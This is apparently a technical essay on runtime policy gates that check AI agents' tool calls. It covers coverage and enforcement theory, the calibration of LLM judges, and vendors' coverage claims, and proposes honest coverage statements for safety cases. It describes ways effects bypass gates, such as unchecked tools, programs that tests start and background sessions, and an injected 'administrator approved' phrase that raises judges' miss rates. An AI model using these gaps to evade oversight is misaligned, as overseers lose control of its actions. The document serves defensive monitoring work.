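"The gate checked every gated call" is nearly true by definition, because a gated call is one that goes to the gate. It would still be true if the team had connected only one of eight tools to the gate. To conclude that "the gate checked every harmful effect", the manager also needs to know that every harmful effect comes from a gated call. That depends on the other tools, the programs they start and the services they reach, so nobody can establish it by examining the gate.

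A valid argument has to be about a stated set of effects, E. Let P be a policy that those effects should satisfy.

1. Coverage: the gate checks every effect in E before it happens.
2. Decision: if an effect in E would violate P, the gate refuses it.
3. Refusal: an effect that the gate refuses does not happen.
4. Therefore, no effect in E violates P.

Suppose an effect in E violated P. The gate checked it by the coverage premise and refused it by the decision premise, so it never happened by the refusal premise, which is a contradiction. The argument does not cover effects outside E. A team can make the premises easier to satisfy by choosing a small E, such as emails sent through send_email. This is legitimate if the team names the set in its claim, but not if it lets readers assume that E is everything the assistant does.

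In practice each premise holds only partly. Of the effects in E that would violate P, let u be the share that bypass the gate. Let m be the share of the checked ones that the gate wrongly allows, and r the share of the refused ones that happen anyway. Then

share of violations that happen = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − m)(1 − r) ≤ u + m + r

If u is 1%, m is 11% and r is 2%, about 14% of attempted violations happen. Perfect coverage would only lower this to 13%, so a team with these rates should work on its gate's decisions. In the release assistant's month, u would be 40% if harmful effects bypassed the gate as often as other effects did. Better coverage would help most in that case.

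Each premise needs its own kind of evidence:

| Premise | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | a record of effects from outside the gate, compared with the gate's decisions | the gate's own log |
| Decision | tests on labelled cases from E, or a proof about the decision code and its inputs | the number of calls the gate blocked |
| Refusal | refused test actions whose effects the team then looks for, including during crashes and timeouts | a log entry that reads "denied" |

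### Evidence for the coverage premise

Some premises of a safety claim can have much stronger evidence than others, as with SoundGate, an external program that tools must get permission from before causing an effect. Khan's guarantee is that if every operation waits for a release before it acts, the gate's rules about approval, rejection, repetition and cancellation hold for every run.

The evidence for the rules is unusually strong. Khan proved them for a model of the decision code, then ran the model and the real program on the same 12 million random operations and found no difference. By the 3/n bound, the two disagree on fewer than about one in four million operations like those tested. The work also exposed bugs, including one that could release a held effect twice.

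Khan writes that the "if" part is "discharged operationally", not proved. It relies on wrappers that developers must remember to add, a program that searches the code for direct calls but misses some kinds, and the kernel limits on network traffic. Calling SoundGate a "formally verified gate" is accurate for its decision logic, but a reader could easily assume that the proof also covers whether effects reach the gate.

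Khan's wording avoids this. Khan calls the mediation "network-complete" when the network limits are in place, meaning that every network effect of a confined process must go through the gate. Khan reserves "environment-complete" for setups that also control files, local messages and shared memory. A vendor who names the channel this way makes a strong claim that a customer can test.

*guardscope* suggests that vendors of commercial products publish which paths their control inspects, measured under a protocol that checks the answers against kernel records. This would be better than a vendor's own list, but a customer would still need to know how often its agent uses each path.

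### Which policies a gate can enforce

A gate that observes every effect in E may still be unable to enforce P, because some policies can't be enforced by watching actions one at a time. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise Schneider's result, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations occur at a definite point in a run. "Never deploy before the tests have passed" is a safety property, because a premature deployment breaks it the moment it happens.

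A monitor cannot enforce the rule "Send every customer who reports a fault an answer eventually." However long a customer has waited, an answer could still come, so there is never a point when the monitor could step in.

The monitor also has only the steps it observes to work from, and *Enforceable Security Policies* notes that these aren't enough to predict what the program will do next or what it might have done instead. To enforce a rule that a public ticket must reveal nothing about confidential sales figures, the monitor would need to know whether the assistant would have opened the ticket if the figures had been different. FIDES allows this kind of leak, in which the decision to open the ticket reveals something about the figures.

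*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a distinction that Basin et al. drew between actions that a monitor can prevent and actions that it can only observe. If the issue tracker's supplier sends the team a log of notification emails, the team can observe those emails but can't stop them, so a claim to enforce a policy over them would be false even if the log were complete.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents that use tools. A gate enforces a policy if it blocks every violation and never interferes with a run that complies. Ray proves that a gate can do this exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate remembers enough to tell which histories are still acceptable. In one of Ray's examples, the policy is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A gate that must decide immediately can't enforce this, because it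 can't take a payment back and blocking one would interfere with runs that would have complied. A mechanism that holds the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce it, which is the theoretical advantage *Kairos* claims for holding.

The proof also takes some facts as given. Ray imagines an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules:

- It must not pay any recipient more than a fixed amount per day.
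- It must send nothing after the user withdraws access.
- It must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list.

The gate can enforce the limit with a counter for each recipient and a reliable clock, and the withdrawal rule with one stored fact. The last rule requires recognising personal information, and a language model doing that will make mistakes. Ray therefore uses "certified" to mean only that the gate enforces the policy given correct answers to fixed questions, or that the risk stays below a bound under stated statistical assumptions. Neither meaning implies that the gate interprets every message correctly.

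Another advantage of simple rules is that a program can check whether they would ever block anything. This works if counters only go up and the rules compare them with fixed limits, which is enough to express spending limits and access withdrawals. Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can do this check for every set of rules.

### When a statistical guarantee says little

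If the gate relies on a fallible judge, a team can use examples to set the judge's threshold so that its miss rate stays below a target. Ray tried this with 23 language-model judges on 132 short texts, 35 of which described attacks. With a target of 5%, every threshold the method chose made the judge block everything, so the gate would miss no violations but would be useless.

This probably reflects the sample more than the judges. Setting the threshold used half of the 35 attack texts, which is 17 or 18, and the standard method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate for any rule other than blocking everything. With a 10% target, the judge Ray examined most closely missed only 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless texts. A claim about misses should therefore always include the false-block rate.

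The threshold is also valid only for cases like the examples. When Ray added a 16-token phrase saying that an administrator had already approved the request, the miss rates of eight out of eleven judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. A team that tested its gate only on ordinary mistakes has little evidence of how well it stops attackers.

A gate can change what the agent does next, so records from an agent without a gate don't fully predict how it will behave with one. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a strict gate. Of the attacks, 34 succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. The gate still clearly improved security. In a larger set of 949 runs, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, although the gate blocked 78% of calls and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

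Ray proposes that reports on such gates should state, at a minimum, what the rules can express, which information the gate trusts, the chosen rates of misses and false blocks, whether the agent can tell that the gate blocked it, and which cases and assumptions support any guarantee. This is a good list for the decision premise, but reports also need a separate account of coverage, because the theory starts from actions already proposed to the gate.

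### How four published statements describe their limits

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a check that sits between a model's tool calls and their execution. Its subtitle is "No Tool Call Left Unchecked", but under the paper's threat model, the system doesn't defend against direct calls to tools or services made outside the client software it has modified. An accurate subtitle would be "no tool call left unchecked in an instrumented client". Even if the original were true, it would be a claim about tool calls rather than effects.

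The abstract is more careful than the title because it limits the claim to attacks "in the suite", all 48 of which AEGIS blocked. If these were a random sample of real attacks, that result would support a miss rate below about 6%. But they are a selection of known techniques, and Yuan and colleagues say the system may miss new variants. The body of the paper states these limits, but people will mostly quote the title.

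In April 2026, Microsoft published a post with a coverage table for its Agent Governance Toolkit. The table lists ten MCP risks compiled by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, and marks seven "Yes" and three "Partial". The post describes the seven as "fully covered". The table usefully shows which risks the product has a feature for, but not what share of an agent's actions each feature checks. A buyer comparing two products could easily misread seven out of ten as meaning that the toolkit checks 70% of an agent's actions.

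The table has a "Yes" for "Context Injection & Over-Sharing". Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a case the toolkit can't detect, in which an agent retrieves a confidential personnel document with a permitted tool and summarises it in a permitted chat message. OWASP's category may be narrower than its name suggests, but readers can't tell from the table. "Has a feature that addresses this risk" would be safer than "fully covered".

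The limitations page is much better. It explains that if a developer adds the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, every action goes through while the dashboard still shows "governed". It also says the audit log records attempts rather than outcomes, and it names the outside analysts who found several of the gaps. The April post includes the most important limit too, which is that the toolkit doesn't connect a series of individually permitted calls. The post links to the full list, but a reader who stops at the table will miss all of this.

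*Agenra* states its limits as assumptions. Its proofs assume that the application supplies correct information, and that the Python code that translates policies and forwards calls, the content scanners, and the compiler that builds the core all work correctly. It also assumes that every relevant send, write and delegation goes through a point the policy describes, and that calls arrive one at a time. The paper adds that the separation between agent and monitor would not confine arbitrary Python code.

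The paper also states that passing the compatibility check doesn't make a revision safe. In its main example, an agent may send a public summary of a report to Alice once. Raising the limit to two keeps every workflow that used to work, so the revision passes the check, but it also permits a second message. The monitor can enforce only the rules in the policy, so if the policy's writer forgets to require that the text come from the approved summary tool, the monitor will let other public text go to Alice.

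Researchers can use this list as it stands, but an operator has to turn each assumption into a check and make someone responsible for it. For example, "tools perform only their declared effects" becomes a test that compares each tool's declared effects with a record of what it changed.

HOL, the company behind Guard, a product that checks the actions of coding agents, publishes a list of Guard's known coverage gaps for 15 harnesses. Each entry links to the version of the source code that supports it. In Claude Code, for example, background sessions without an active terminal don't send events to Guard. For one editor, HOL reports protection as unverified until someone has seen Guard refuse a live call there. HOL explains that a gap means the public evidence doesn't justify calling the action protected, though another control may still cover it.

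Two related pages limit what HOL can say elsewhere. HOL's register gives each of its 31 product claims a status and an expiry date. The rules require a denominator, a method and a dated source for any figure that changes, and unsupported actions "must not be described as protected". HOL's *Corrections and retractions* records that the company corrected a claim that every tool call needs approval and withdrew a claim of support for a particular editor.

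This is the most useful of the four for someone deciding what else to install, but it doesn't measure how much activity falls into each gap. It marks three harnesses as failing open and the other twelve as "surface specific", from which an operator can learn only that the answer varies. All 31 claims expire on 8 September 2026, so the date seems to be a calendar reminder rather than an estimate of how quickly each fact will go out of date.

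### The parts of a coverage statement

A coverage statement combines what these examples do well. It should have nine parts:

| Part | What it says | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected effects | which changes and disclosures the claim is about, and how the team counts them | readers assume that it covers everything |
| Configuration and version | the harness, gate, tools, labels and model in use | readers apply the figures to a different setup |
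| Checked paths | routes on which the team has seen the gate make a decision | nobody can repeat the test |
| Known unchecked paths | routes on which effects happen without a check, the most harmful first | nobody adds another control |
| Untested paths | routes the team knows about but hasn't tried | silence looks like coverage |
| Failure behaviour | what happens to each tool's calls when the check crashes, times out or gives an unreadable answer | readers assume that the harness refuses the call |
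| Other controls | what the team relies on for each gap, and who runs it | two teams each think the other handles it |
| Evidence and date | the counts, the source of the effect record, the tests and when they took place | an old figure looks current |
| Changes that void it | events after which the team must measure again | the statement outlives the system it describes |

Unchecked and untested paths need separate entries because they call for different work. If the team knows that a path bypasses the gate, it has to block the path or add another control. If it has never tried the path, it should start with a test, which may show no gap. OpenAI's documentation of which tools its guardrails skip is a good source for the list of unchecked paths, but it doesn't describe what a team's own configuration does.

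Other controls need evidence as well. If the statement relies on backups for the shared archive, someone should have restored a file from them recently.

The list of changes that void the statement should include a new, renamed or relabelled tool, an update to the harness, and access to a new service. It should also include a new model, even if the gate stays the same. Suppose a new model writes and runs more tests, so run_tests causes 60 unchecked effects a month instead of 30. The gate still checks 120 effects, but the total rises to 230, so coverage falls from 60% to 52%.

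### Two statements about the release assistant

Here is a misleading statement about the assistant's first setup:

> A policy gate protects our release assistant. Last month it checked 100% of the assistant's state-changing actions, and no unauthorised action got through.

A person could write this in good faith from the gate's log. The following version is accurate. Its details, like the counts, are invented.

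> In September 2026 our gate checked 120 of the 200 effects we recorded from the release assistant (60%). It did not check the assistant's tests, which twice deleted files from a shared archive. The gate checks calls to write_file, send_email and deploy before they run. It did not check 30 changes made through the hosted ticket tool, 20 caused by page requests, or 30 made by programs that the tests started. We have not tested programs that keep running after a call ends, and our records leave out emails that the issue tracker sends by itself. If the gate fails, the harness refuses deployments and emails but lets file edits continue. We rely on the tracker's permissions for ticket changes and on nightly backups for the archive, and we last restored a file from those backups on 14 September. The counts come from our mail server, issue tracker, build server and machines, and they don't measure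 whether the gate decided correctly. They apply to configuration 14, which names the model and tool versions, and will no longer apply if we change the model, the harness, a tool or a label, or connect a new service.

The differences are as follows:

| Misleading wording | Problem | What the accurate version does |
|---|---|---|
| "protects" | claims a result, when the evidence is only about checks | says "checked", and adds that this is not a measure of correct decisions |
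| "100%" | counts only calls to tools that the team had already connected and labelled | counts all recorded effects |
| "state-changing actions" | ticket changes and deleted files change state too | names the three tools |
| "no unauthorised action got through" | the log can't show actions that never reached the gate | names the gaps and the worst thing that happened in them |
| "Last month" | goes out of date without warning | gives the date, the configuration and the changes that void the figures |
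| nothing about failures | suggests that the check always runs | says which calls continue when the gate fails |

The 60% describes a single month. To use it as an estimate for other months with the same configuration, the team should add the interval of about 53% to 67%. Leading with the 91% for serious effects would be almost as misleading as leading with the 100%, unless the team reported the archive deletions alongside it.

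### Using the statement in a safety case

In some industries, an operator must write a safety case before it can run a dangerous system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format with three elements: a claim, which is a statement that is true or false; evidence, such as test results, which establishes facts; and an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim.

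A coverage statement is evidence in this format. For example, the release assistant's team might claim that the assistant won't send confidential information to outsiders without approval. The three premises of the conditional argument become smaller claims that support this one. The coverage statement supports only the smaller claim about coverage, while tests of the approval rule and of refused emails support the other two.

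A safety case can record defeaters, which are facts that could undo a claim. Each known gap in a coverage statement, such as an unchecked path, is a possible defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. It records defeaters alongside claims, evidence, and warrants, which state what a step in the argument depends on.

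The claim about confidential information already has a gap, because the issue tracker emails every comment to people at other companies. The team can either turn off those notifications and add the tracker's settings as evidence, or narrow the claim to emails sent through send_email.

Narrowing the claim is honest, but the team then has to check whether it is still strong enough for the decision. A manager can't tell from a claim about one tool whether confidential data can leave the company.

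The RobotCorp case also shows what to do when the evidence isn't ready. Its decision-maker wants to know whether to fund more work, so the case claims only that once the planned controls exist and tests have shown that they work, someone could argue that the agent is safe to deploy. At 60% coverage, the release assistant's team is in a similar position. It could reasonably ask for time to connect update_ticket and confine the tests, but it would have a hard time defending unattended use.

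Lee and colleagues explain why such a case needs upkeep. Traditional safety cases mostly stay valid until the next design change, but an AI application often runs on another company's model, which may change without the operator's agreement. The operator therefore can't assume that the system it assessed is the one now running. Lee and colleagues recommend linking claims to live measurements. For the release assistant, the operator could do this by comparing effects with gate decisions each week and reopening the case if the result fell below an agreed level.

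### Whether disclosure helps attackers

People who plant instructions in web pages usually can't see the team's configuration. If the team announces that nobody checks programs started by run_tests, an attacker learns to target test files rather than send_email. One missed path may be enough for an attack, and the statement lists them. The team may also be unable to fix a gap soon, for example if it is in a hosted tool, so the announcement could help attackers for months before it helps anyone else.

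This is a good argument for keeping some details private, but a weaker one for keeping quiet about the gaps altogether. The classes of gap are already public. Researchers have listed them, vendors document many of them, and any serious attacker will try the obvious ones. Customers and colleagues are less likely to know about them, and they can't add a control for a gap they have never heard of. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles include open design, under which a system's security should not depend on attackers being ignorant of how it works. By that principle, a gate's safety should not depend on its unchecked paths staying secret.

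The team should name each class of gap publicly and restrict the details that mainly help an attacker. For example, it can publish that the gate doesn't check changes made by programs that the tests start. Only auditors and the people fixing the problem should be told which folders and accounts those programs can reach, the thresholds of any automatic judge, and the exact wording that got past the judge. If a new gap is serious and easy to use, the team should disable the tool before publishing the gap, and set a deadline for publishing it.

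### Whether anyone reads the qualifications

Most people who hear about a gate will see only a title, a sales page or a green mark on a dashboard. A page of limits may make things worse, because the vendor can point to it after an accident while still benefiting from the impression the headline gave. The accurate statement about the release assistant is four paragraphs long, and a busy manager will probably read only the first sentence.

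The first sentence of a safety claim should still be true if the reader stops there, which is why the accurate statement begins with 60% and the deleted files. "No Tool Call Left Unchecked" and "fully covered" don't meet this standard, because readers need the threat model to correct them. A headline should be rewritten if its qualification reverses it rather than making it more precise.

The details can also be useful even if few people read them. An auditor, a buyer's security engineer or the person adding the next tool will look up the one line that concerns them. HOL's register also controls what the company's other pages may say, which protects readers who never open it. A team could do the same by taking its dashboard's wording from the coverage statement, so that the dashboard shows "120 of 200 effects checked in September" instead of "governed".

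### Whether a partial gate is worse than none

A team without a gate knows that its agent is unsupervised, so it will probably keep the agent away from anything valuable. Once a gate is running, the same team may give the agent production passwords and stop reading the logs. If the gate checks only 60% of effects, the agent could do more damage than it did without the gate.

We can work out when this happens. Suppose that the gate stops a share s of harmful effects, and that the team responds by giving the agent k times as many chances to cause harm. The team is worse off if

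k × (1 − s) > 1

With 60% coverage and decisions as good as those of the classifier in Anthropic's experiment, s is about 53%, so the team loses the benefit once it gives the agent more than about 2.1 times as many chances. If the gate relies on people who approve requests as readily as the paid testers did, s is about 8%, and the team loses the benefit with a 9% increase in chances, which a small expansion of the agent's duties could easily cause.

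The objection is therefore right about some teams. But the damage comes from the extra access, which the team chooses to grant. A gate that stops half of the harmful effects is worth having if the agent's access stays the same, and an accurate coverage statement gives the team a reason not to expand it. The team can also extend the assistant's access only along paths that the gate checks. At 60% coverage, the assistant might deploy to production through the gated tool, while run_tests stays on a machine with no production passwords and no shared archive.
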